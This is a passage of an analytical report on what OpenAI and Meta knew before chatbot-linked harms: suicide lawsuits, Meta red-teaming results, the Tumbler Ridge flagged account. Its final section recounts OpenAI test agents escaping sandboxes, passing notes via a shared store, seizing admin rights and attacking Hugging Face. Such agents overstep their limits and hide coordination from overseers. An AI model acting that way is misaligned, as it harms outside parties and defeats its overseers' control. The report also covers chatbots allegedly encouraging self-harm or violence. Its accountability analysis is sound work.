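In the same announcement, OpenAI reported how two versions of GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, handled difficult conversations in tests. On suicide and self-harm, the August 2025 version behaved as OpenAI wanted 77% of the time, and the October version 91%. The score rose from 50% to 97% on emotional reliance, and from 27% to 92% on other mental-health problems, such as delusions. Clinicians found that the October version gave 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm than GPT-4o.

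OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the new tests for reliance and mental health around cases that its existing models handled poorly. The low scores therefore do not reflect how the models perform in ordinary conversations. The clinicians also agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time.

These results come much closer to showing that OpenAI knew of a specific weakness in a specific product. However, OpenAI published them in October 2025, after the deaths in the main lawsuits, and they do not show what it knew about GPT-4o that spring. OpenAI says it was already testing how its models answered questions about suicide before releasing them. GPT-4o's results on those earlier tests would be more useful to a court than the October figures.

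### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon started telling it about suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that the chatbot encouraged him, and that OpenAI put profits ahead of children's safety and failed to warn parents about "known dangers".

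OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It attributed the harm to his "misuse", including "unforeseeable use", and pointed out that its terms forbid users from seeking advice about self-harm. It also said Raine had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts went back to age 11 and that he had asked people around him for help without getting it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" and said Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The chat logs are under seal, so the public can't check either side's account of them.

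The word "unforeseeable" matters because courts ask whether a reasonable company in the same position would have expected this kind of harm. OpenAI's position is weak if it means suicidal users in general. Its red-teamers had tested GPT-4o on self-harm, and it had forbidden that use, so it had already considered the risk. OpenAI may mean only that it couldn't have predicted how this particular teenager would use the product. That argument is more plausible, but it depends on the sealed logs.

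Raine died about two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the update can't have contributed to his death, and the testers' doubts about it were not a warning that OpenAI ignored in his case. The system card and the studies of emotional use came out before he died, but they are about attachment. The discussions of sycophancy in GPT-4o that had been going on "for a while" could be more useful to Raine's family. If they began before April and dealt with vulnerable users, they would be much more direct evidence of what OpenAI knew about the product he used.

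Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions and convinced him that she was trying to kill him. Before the deaths, OpenAI had publicly linked sycophancy to mental-health risks, but it had also withdrawn the April update. The estate would therefore still need to show that the remaining version was unsafe and that OpenAI knew it.

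The rulings so far have been procedural. In early 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought Raine and similar cases together before one judge. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts 12. The lawyers' request for coordination described eight cases, five of which concern deaths, including those of two minors. Coordination lets the families share discovery of OpenAI's internal documents.

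In April 2026 federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the Soelberg estate's suit. OpenAI had argued that the suit duplicated a state case over Adams's death, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Seeborg decided that the two cases were different enough for both to continue. He did not decide whether ChatGPT caused the deaths or what OpenAI knew.

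### The states' lawsuits

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta and others about "sycophantic and delusional" answers, citing at least six deaths, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. OpenAI had therefore been alerted to the general risk by then.

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state accuses the company of knowingly releasing a dangerous product and "suppressing internal safety warnings", according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* reports that Texas has also sued, alleging that OpenAI sold an undertrained chatbot without adequate safeguards.

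On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. They mainly accuse it of telling the public, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states say OpenAI deliberately used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to keep people using the product and make them dependent on it. The states also argue that whistleblowers and other insiders had made OpenAI aware of the dangers, and that it rushed from one release to the next without enough testing.

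The post-mortem supports only part of this. It confirms that OpenAI gave users' approval too much weight and released an update despite its testers' doubts. But OpenAI presents the sycophancy as an accident, and withdrawing the update within days fits that explanation better than a plan to make people dependent. Internal messages about why OpenAI added the thumbs signal could change this conclusion, particularly if staff discussed keeping users on the product for longer.

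What OpenAI knew may also be easier to connect to a claim of deception than to a claim about a death. The Raines have to link the company's conduct to their son's death, while the states can compare what OpenAI told parents with what its researchers were finding. Even knowledge of a general risk could be important to that comparison.

The states want financial penalties and changes to how ChatGPT works, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that no system is perfect and that the company would keep improving protections such as parental controls and break reminders, Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports.

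The states coordinated the eight suits they filed on one day, using the same outside lawyers and long identical passages, so the suits are not eight independent findings about OpenAI.

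## Meta's tests and staff warnings about chatbots and minors

New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has gone much further than the cases over ChatGPT. A jury and a judge have both ruled against the company. Some of what Meta's safety staff wrote about chatbots became public in January 2026, two years after they wrote it.

Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, sued Meta in December 2023, mainly over adults who used Facebook and Instagram to find and exploit children. The case later grew to include Meta's chatbots, which the company calls AI characters. Each has an invented personality, and users can talk to it as a friend or a romantic partner.

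### What the safety staff wrote

In January 2024, about a month after New Mexico sued, Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, objected to a product that would let adults create romantic characters under 18, writing that he did not believe making and marketing it was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, also wanted to block such characters because they sexualise minors. Their messages are among the documents Meta had to hand over in discovery, and the news site Storyboard18 describes them in a summary of Reuters' reporting.

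Members of Meta's safety and integrity teams, who deal with abuse of its products, repeatedly raised concerns about offering chatbots as companions for romantic and sexual scenarios. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, warned that sexualised conversations could become the main way teenagers used the chatbots, and that society would react badly.

Some employees wanted parents to be able to switch the chatbots off. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes one employee telling another that staff had "pushed hard" for such controls, but that "GenAI leadership pushed back stating Mark decision". "GenAI" means generative AI, and "Mark" is Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Storyboard18 dates the exchanges about parental controls to March 2024, when Meta teams were also working on romantic chatbots that under-18s could use.

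### What the documents show about Zuckerberg

Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages that the state made public. The main evidence of his views is a summary of a meeting in February 2024. According to the summary, he thought Meta should restrict its AI companions less than the safety teams proposed, and he wanted to emphasise "choice and non-censorship". He also wanted to block sexually explicit conversations for younger teenagers.

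This evidence is second-hand, and the message about parental controls is third-hand, since an employee was repeating what managers had said about Zuckerberg's decision. It may leave out his reasons or conditions he attached. But employees wrote both documents at the time, as part of their work, and both suggest that he wanted fewer restrictions than his safety staff did.

New Mexico's lawyers wrote that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its staff's recommendations and declined to impose reasonable protections. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg approved minors' access to companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions.

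Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the state of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture", as quoted in The Western Journal. He said the same documents show Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create romantic characters who are minors.

If Stone is right, Zuckerberg agreed with Sinha and Davis about the characters that worried them most. The remaining disagreement is about romantic conversations without explicit content, and about parental controls. Meta told Engadget that parents had long been able to see whether their teenagers were chatting with AI characters, and that in October 2025 it had announced tools to give parents more control. It did not deny that Zuckerberg had rejected such controls in 2024.

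The state's lawyers may well have been selective, but Meta has the rest of the correspondence. If it has a document in which Zuckerberg accepted parental controls, or explained why they would not work, it would answer the state much better by producing that document than by complaining about selection.

### The chatbots that Meta released

Meta opened AI Studio, which lets people create their own chatbots, to the public in July 2024, about four months after the exchanges about parental controls. The staff warnings were therefore better recorded and shared than most predictions, since employees wrote them down and senior people received them before the release. The response was weaker, because by Meta's own account it adopted limits on explicit content but did not give parents a way to turn the chatbots off.

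Even the limits apparently didn't work well. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots could hold sexual conversations with minors and be made to play underage characters, which Zuckerberg had supposedly ruled out. The newspaper also reported, nine months before the New Mexico documents became public, that he had wanted looser restrictions. Meta denied that it had overlooked protections for young people.

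In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document on how its chatbots may behave. The rules allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children and to make some racist arguments. A Meta representative told Engadget that the offending passages were hypothetical examples, not policy, and that the company had removed them. According to Storyboard18, Meta also said it had issued the policy in error. Neither explanation is very reassuring. Staff learn a rule's limits from examples, so a wrong example can do just as much damage as a wrong rule.

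The rules affect how one reads the warnings, though they are not themselves a prediction. A developer can call it a malfunction if its chatbot flirts with a 14-year-old against its rules, but not if the rules allowed it. Sinha and his colleagues had been asking where Meta should set limits, and at some point someone at Meta wrote rules that set them in the wrong place.

Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's online safety, independently tested Meta's chatbots and rated them unsafe for under-18s. It found that the safety systems failed when teenagers were at their most vulnerable, and that the chatbots took part in planning dangerous activities.

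Meta suspended teenagers' access to AI characters in January 2026 while it built a version with parental controls. The suspension came about 22 months after its employees had discussed the rejected controls and about two weeks before the New Mexico trial. Meta describes the pause as part of keeping its October promise. The approaching trial may have influenced the timing, but nothing in the published documents shows this.

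### The red-teaming results of June 2025

Two weeks into the trial, Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reported on internal red-teaming results that the state had shown in court. They are dated 6 June 2025 and cover three groups of harmful content:

| Type of content | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 66.8% |
| Sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate | 63.6% |
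| Suicide and self-harm | 54.8% |

The failure rate is the share of the red-teamers' prompts that led the product to break the rules. It does not mean that two-thirds of teenagers' conversations went wrong, because most teenagers aren't usually trying to provoke a chatbot.

Estimating failures in ordinary use also requires knowing how often real users write messages like the test prompts. If one message in a thousand were like them (an invented figure), a failure rate of 66.8% would mean about 670 bad answers per million messages. That is a small share, but a service that handles 100 million messages would give almost 67,000 bad answers.

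Some prompts are also closer to ordinary use than others. A tester may have to invent an elaborate story to get a chatbot to discuss a violent crime, but a suicidal teenager may write exactly what a tester would write. The rate for suicide and self-harm, though the lowest of the three, may therefore be the best guide to what real users would have experienced.

The rates also depend on what the testers counted as a failure. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* describes the failures as violations of Meta's content policies. If those were the rules that Reuters published two months later, the testers would have passed some romantic conversations with children that most parents would consider failures, and the true rate would be higher than 66.8%. The 66.8% figure could also be too high, if the testers dropped prompts that the product handled well. The number of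 prompts, which would help outsiders judge how precise the percentages are, is not widely known.

A comparison with other chatbots would make the results easier to interpret, and Meta was able to make one. In August 2025, it sent more than 45,000 prompts to competitors' chatbots, including ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, in a single round of testing. Many were written as if by children in crisis. Meta called this responsible, industry-standard safety testing. The Decoder reports that the documents WIRED reviewed do not show what Meta did with the answers.

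### Which product did Meta test?

The state and Meta disagree about what the June results describe. Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University and an expert witness for the state, attributed them to Meta's chatbots. His university's summary refers only to "its AI chatbots". Meta says it was testing a product that it never launched, and that it held the product back because of these results.

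If McCoy is right, Meta learned in June 2025 that chatbots teenagers were already using failed most of its tests, and it let teenagers keep using them for another seven months. On Meta's account, the red-teaming worked as it should, because staff found and recorded a danger and told the people who could stop the launch, who then stopped it. Using those results against Meta in court might discourage companies from running such tests.

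Axios's original headline, which NYU Tandon's page has kept, was about Meta's failure to protect children from AI chatbots. Axios later changed it to describe an "unreleased Meta product". The change supports Meta's account, because news organisations don't usually make a change like that without some reason to believe it, although Axios may simply have accepted Meta's statement. Meta would also have been taking a risk by lying about a document that the state's lawyers had.

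The state can point out that AI Studio had been public for almost a year by then. The unreleased product may have used the same underlying model and filters as the chatbots teenagers were already using. If so, both sides could be partly right, because the product was new but its weakness was already present in the released chatbots.

The name of the model, a list of the safeguards that were switched on, and the results of the same test on AI Studio's chatbots could settle much of this. Without them, the percentages are best treated as results for an unreleased product, not as the failure rates of the chatbots that Meta gave to teenagers. But such results give a company a strong reason to run the same test on its older chatbots, and Meta did not say whether it had done so when it explained the cancelled launch.

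This dispute does not affect the evidence about the released chatbots. The Wall Street Journal and Common Sense Media examined products that people could use, and the content rules applied to Meta's chatbots generally. None of these sources gives a failure rate, so they show that the problem existed but not how common it was.

### The verdict and the judge's order

On 24 March 2026, the jury agreed with the state that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had unfairly taken advantage of children's inexperience, Fortune (2026) reports. The state had accused Meta of hiding what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms and about the platforms' effects on children's mental health.

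The jury counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, totaling $375 million. The judge had told jurors to base the count on the number of under-18s in New Mexico who used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks. The 75,000 figure is therefore an estimate of misled users, not of harmful chatbot conversations.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, and ruled on 6 August that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right everyone shares. He ordered the company to pay another $567 million into a fund, mostly for treating young people. He explained his reasoning in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

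Biedscheid relied heavily on internal research when he wrote about Instagram and Facebook. In June 2019, for example, Meta found that 26% of the people it recommended to "groomers", adults who win children's trust to abuse them, were teenagers. He also found that Meta's published enforcement reports did not adequately inform the public of the risks to young users. An expert had testified that these reports measure how well Meta detects problems rather than how often people experience them.

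In the much shorter part of the judgment about chatbots, Biedscheid cites neither the staff warnings of 2024 nor the red-teaming results. He points out that Meta spent much of the case explaining how teenagers get around its age checks, then expressed "exasperated surprise" that they did not use its chatbots as instructed. He concludes that such misuse was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected".

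Biedscheid considered Meta's knowledge of how teenagers behave enough to make the harm foreseeable, even without an employee who had forecast it. In other cases, a developer that keeps no written predictions about a product may therefore still lose the argument over foreseeability if it has plenty of experience with the same users.

Biedscheid ordered Meta to prevent under-18s in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots, and to prevent adults there from using the chatbots to simulate or discuss such conversations with a minor. The order lasts five years, and Meta must file public compliance reports twice a year. Biedscheid wrote that his orders apply to Facebook and Instagram but not WhatsApp, so they may not cover teenagers who talk to Meta's chatbots on WhatsApp.

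None of this is final, because Meta plans to appeal (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*, 2026). Torrez thinks the appeal could take "months, if not years" (Source NM, *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws*, 2026). The five-year period is paused during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

### The settlement with other states

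Later in August 2026, Meta agreed to pay 47 other states, the District of Columbia and several territories up to $17.1 billion over claims that its platforms are addictive and dangerous to children, as News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) reports. The terms described in News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026) cover social media rather than chatbots, and include a two-hour daily limit for teenagers and a ban on misleading claims about Meta's safety tools.

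The settlement sets up an independent foundation to study teenagers' wellbeing and requires an independent auditor to assess whether Meta has introduced the promised safety features and whether they work. The auditor should make it harder for Meta to withhold bad results, at least for those features. But neither of these terms, as News Anyway describes them, would require Meta to publish red-teaming results for a chatbot. The public learned of the June 2025 results eight months after Meta recorded them, and only because New Mexico took its case to trial.

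## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the account OpenAI had flagged

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia, Canada. She then killed five children and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The attack wounded another 27 people, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026).

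OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months before the attack because of messages about violence. The dispute is over whether OpenAI should have passed its concerns about her to the police, whereas most of the predictions at OpenAI and Meta described so far were about products.

### What OpenAI saw in June 2025

OpenAI gave its fullest account in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, two weeks after the shooting. Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". According to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a policy brief by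 Owen and Hayes for the Canadian government, the software flagged her conversations several times in June.

The victims' families say the account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). The phrase may be the name of a broad category that covers both a violent story and a real plot, so we can't tell from it how alarming the messages were. The flag may therefore be consistent with OpenAI's statement that it found no credible and imminent planning, though the two seem to conflict.

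Accounts of what the staff recommended differ. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that about a dozen employees debated whether to act, according to The Standard. According to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026), the plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the account believed its user posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. Cia Edmonds, whose 12-year-old daughter survived gunshot wounds to the head and neck, put the number at 12, as quoted in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims’ families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026). She may have been counting everyone in the debate, including those who opposed a referral.

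*Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it had considered alerting the police. Mother Jones (2026) reports that company leaders made the final decision. The recommendation by two reviewers is still only alleged, but the allegation is specific enough that internal messages could confirm or refute it. If it is true, staff warned OpenAI about a particular person, and the warning reached people who could act on it.

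### The rule for telling the police

In 2025 OpenAI referred a user to the police only if it saw "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to a company statement quoted by The Post Millennial. The risk had to meet both conditions. For example, someone who owns a gun and writes for weeks about shooting classmates may be a credible threat, but the threat may not look imminent if they never mention a date.

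British Columbia alleges that the reviewers found a credible risk and that OpenAI's leaders responded by applying the higher threshold, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The reviewers and leaders may therefore have agreed about how dangerous the shooter was and disagreed only about the threshold. OpenAI may have applied the threshold correctly, since the shooting was eight months away, but that threshold was poorly suited to someone who stays dangerous for a long time.

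O'Leary told Solomon that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. Reviewers still look for an imminent and credible risk, but they now recognise that a user may pose one without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police under the new criteria.

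O'Leary wrote on 26 February that OpenAI had begun working with the experts "several months ago", which suggests that the work started before the shooting. If the new criteria were also in force by then, applying them to old cases would have led OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar, whose account it had on record. O'Leary gave no date for the new criteria and did not mention any review of old cases. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon asked Altman in March to have OpenAI reassess every message it had flagged in the past year.

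### After the ban

Van Rootselaar had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return did not detect her, and the company found the account only after her name became public.

OpenAI now argues that her later activity gave little warning. Its lawyers say her use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three from November, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). Because these figures continue past the June ban, they must include the second account. They weaken the idea that she announced her plan to ChatGPT, but they don't show how often she wrote about violence. A user may also send fewer messages because she has lost interest or because she has already decided what to do.

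OpenAI did well at recording the danger, since its software detected the account and its staff examined it. But it shared the information only internally. It banned the account, which enforced the company's rules but didn't make anyone in Tumbler Ridge safer. When a developer discovers a flaw in a model, it can usually retrain or withdraw the model without telling outsiders. When the danger is a person, police, relatives or doctors have to intervene, so most of what the developer can usefully do is share its prediction with them.

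After the shooting, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which was investigating the attack. British Columbia's government complained that OpenAI had asked it for a police contact without telling any member of the government that the company had potential evidence. But it was reasonable for OpenAI to go to the police first, because the messages were evidence in a murder investigation.

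### Why most flagged users would never attack anyone

False alarms already make OpenAI's estimates of suicidal users fragile, and they are a bigger problem here because attackers are far rarer. Imagine again that ChatGPT has 800 million users, and that 500 of them will carry out a serious attack within a year and show signs of it in their chats. The software flags 99% of these attackers and 0.1% of all other users. Human reviewers then refer 90% of the flagged attackers and 1% of the other flagged users to the police. All these figures are invented except the 800 million.

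| Stage | Future attackers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 500 | about 800 million |
| Flagged by software | 495 | about 800,000 |
| Referred to police | about 446 | about 8,000 |

The share of flagged users who are future attackers is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of all users who will attack, s is the share of attackers the software flags, and f is the share of other users it wrongly flags. In this example, that share is about one in 1,600, and it rises to about one in 19 after human review. For half of the referrals to be correct, reviewers would have to cut their rate of wrong referrals from one in 100 to about one in 1,800.

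Real reviewers would probably do worse than the table suggests. They read the same messages that the software scans, so a convincing piece of violent fiction that the software wrongly flags could fool them too.

The calculation is a good defence of OpenAI's decision not to report everyone its software flags, but a much weaker defence of its decision about Van Rootselaar. By the time the leaders considered her account, the software had flagged it and, if the plaintiffs are right, two reviewers had recommended a referral. Her case belonged in the last row of the table, where the odds are far higher. It would be most useful to know how many other accounts OpenAI's reviewers wanted to report that year. The leaders could easily have reported ten, but reporting ten thousand would have been much harder.

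### Staying silent or calling the police

A referral can be worthwhile even if it is probably wrong. In the example, police would have to look into 19 people to find one future attacker, and many would gladly do so to prevent a school shooting. The benefit also depends on whether the police can stop the attacker once they know. British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. But Mother Jones reports that local police already knew about other worrying behaviour by Van Rootselaar. A call from OpenAI might have changed nothing, or it might have persuaded them to act. The police files would help show which is more likely.

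Reporting can harm people like the other 8,000 in the example. Some would be novelists, some teenagers showing off, and some ill and frightened by their own thoughts. A visit from armed officers can be dangerous for someone in a mental-health crisis. In some countries the police may use a report about violence to target a political opponent. If people expect a chatbot to report them, those who most need to talk about violent thoughts may stop doing so, or move to a service that nobody monitors.

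The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* discusses this issue in an interview with Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal. Signal collects no user data, so it almost certainly carries illegal activity that Whittaker doesn't know about. If a law required companies to report what they find, a company could avoid that duty by not looking.

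Privacy is a less convincing reason for not alerting the police in Van Rootselaar's case, because OpenAI's software had already scanned her conversations and its staff had reviewed them. Withholding the conversations kept them private only from the police. British Columbia points out that OpenAI also had her name, email address and approximate location. The company's privacy policy allowed, but did not require, it to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public.

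OpenAI's new rule seems better than the old one, because trained reviewers who consider someone a credible threat should be able to refer that person to the police without knowing when they might act. Whether OpenAI will report too many harmless people under the rule depends on how many referrals it makes and what the police find when they follow up. O'Leary promised to work on transparency about these reports, and publishing both the number of referrals and their outcomes would be a good start.

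### What Canadian authorities have found

As of November 2026, no Canadian authority appears to have published findings about OpenAI's decision. Canada's AI Safety Institute gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" in April, and Solomon promised a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for its policies and for details of ChatGPT's interactions with the shooter. OpenAI did not comply, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The commissioner opened an investigation in June and ordered the company to produce the information in September, and OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. The investigation is about how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its answers could have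 influenced the shooter's behaviour, so it may reveal little about why OpenAI didn't call the police.

### British Columbia's lawsuit

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, the same month Altman apologised for not alerting the police. DW reports that David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Another 30 people who were at the school sued in September, accusing OpenAI's executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

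British Columbia and the local school district filed their own suit in San Francisco on 21 September. They accuse OpenAI and Altman of negligence, selling a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting". They want changes to ChatGPT and compensation that includes the cost of a new school, since the old one never reopened.

The suit alleges both that OpenAI failed to warn anyone and that ChatGPT itself encouraged the shooter. For the second claim, British Columbia cites OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, which told ChatGPT to "assume best intentions". *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes the chatbot's advice as "You can still be twisted" and "Just be clever about it." OpenAI could be liable for such answers even if no employee had seen the account.

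On 18 November OpenAI asked the federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, to dismiss all 41 lawsuits over the shooting. It argues that conversations with chatbots deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games, and that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. If the free-speech argument succeeds, it would seem to help OpenAI more against claims about what ChatGPT wrote than against claims about the company's failure to call the police.

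OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn. American law doesn't generally require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime, but California makes an exception for psychotherapists whose patients threaten others. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that the same duty should apply to OpenAI because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. If Corley agrees that there was no duty, the families could lose this part of the case even if they prove that OpenAI's reviewers predicted the attack.

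OpenAI also wants Canadian courts to hear the cases, because the police officers, health workers and school officials who knew the shooter are in British Columbia, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). The plaintiffs respond that nearly everyone who reviewed her account was in California. The choice of country could also affect how much money the families recover. Their lawyers say that Canada caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000, and that parents of a wrongfully killed child often recover nothing under British Columbia's law.

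On 17 December, Corley is due to hear the arguments about location and a request from The Wall Street Journal's publisher to unseal the court records. OpenAI wants the full chat history to stay sealed, arguing that its release could harm the RCMP's investigation. British Columbia says this would hide more than 29,000 messages, and proposes blacking out only the sensitive parts. The messages would show what information OpenAI's reviewers had. The families will also need the company's internal discussions from June 2025 to learn what the reviewers recommended and why the leaders refused, but they are unlikely to get them unless a court lets their cases reach discovery.

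## Warning signs before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI has published a dated account of the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Outsiders therefore know much more about that period than about OpenAI's review of the Tumbler Ridge shooter, because they have not seen what the reviewers wrote. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and no person directed it. While taking a test, the agents copied private data and code from Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

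Most of the dates come from the technical report that OpenAI released on 26 August 2026. OpenAI wrote the report after learning of the attack and quoted none of the tickets or messages that staff had written as the events happened.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The agents worked in separate sandboxes but all installed software from the same internal store, Artifactory.

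| Date (2026) | What the agents did | Who at OpenAI knew | Record from the time | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Probed the store and left each other notes in it | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has said | Server logs and the notes | None |
| 26 May | Reached the internet | An internal team saw some of it | Server logs; nothing published from the team | None that OpenAI has described |
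| 26–27 June | Took control of the store and scanned other machines | On-call staff | Automated alert | Investigated and let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders and their leaders | Security incident | Rebuilt the store and told its maker about a flaw |
| 7–10 July | Began new tests and got out again | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has said | Server logs and transcripts | None, after approving the restart |
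| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has said | Server logs and transcripts | None |
| 19–21 July | Broke into OpenAI's own research systems | Security staff, then executives | Automated alert | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face and the public |

### Impossible tasks in May

The trouble began with tasks that the agents could not complete. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which required files on Google Drive although the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to make the software store fetch the files. The attempt failed but left a stray file in the store. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file about proteins left a note in the store for any agent that might have a copy: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

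By 13 May other agents had found such notes and were adding their own. OpenAI had given them all the same password, so they could do this without hacking anything.

Forlini (2026) reports that Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, two OpenAI employees who spoke at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, traced the origins of the attack to 7 May. The one-day difference may be due only to time zones. OpenAI has since found that agents first left a file in the store on 20 April.

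On 13 May, one agent looking for the same protein file went further and searched Hugging Face with a login that someone had exposed online. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, later found evidence that, starting that day, agents had compromised two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that he and other researchers thought this resembled a search for a way in, though they had no evidence that it succeeded. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, called the activity a "clear warning sign".

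The probing would have been a warning sign if anyone at OpenAI had seen it, but nothing published shows that anyone did. Wiedermann-Moeller himself describes the episode as a failure to detect the probing. It is good evidence that OpenAI monitored its agents poorly, but not that the company ignored a warning.

On 26 May agents got the store to fetch pages from the internet, partly by using tips from the notes. The same day, agents doing unrelated work created a page on Hugging Face under someone else's login, using a separate service that gave some tests limited web access. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this second group was connected to the July attack.

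The internal team that noticed the message board around then also saw some internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI does not name the team or say whether it told anyone. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet. This slightly overstates the evidence, because agents were reaching the internet by two routes and the team may have noticed only the second, which could have looked like a badly configured filter. But the team did see agents communicating and going online without permission, and the July attack depended on both.

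### The alert of 27 June

On 26 June agents exploited a flaw that gave them administrator rights over the store, and they created permanent accounts for themselves. The alert about agents scanning OpenAI's research network came the next day.

Two weeks before the attack, the on-call staff learned about the message board through an investigation. They also knew that the agents were moving around the network, but they let the test continue.

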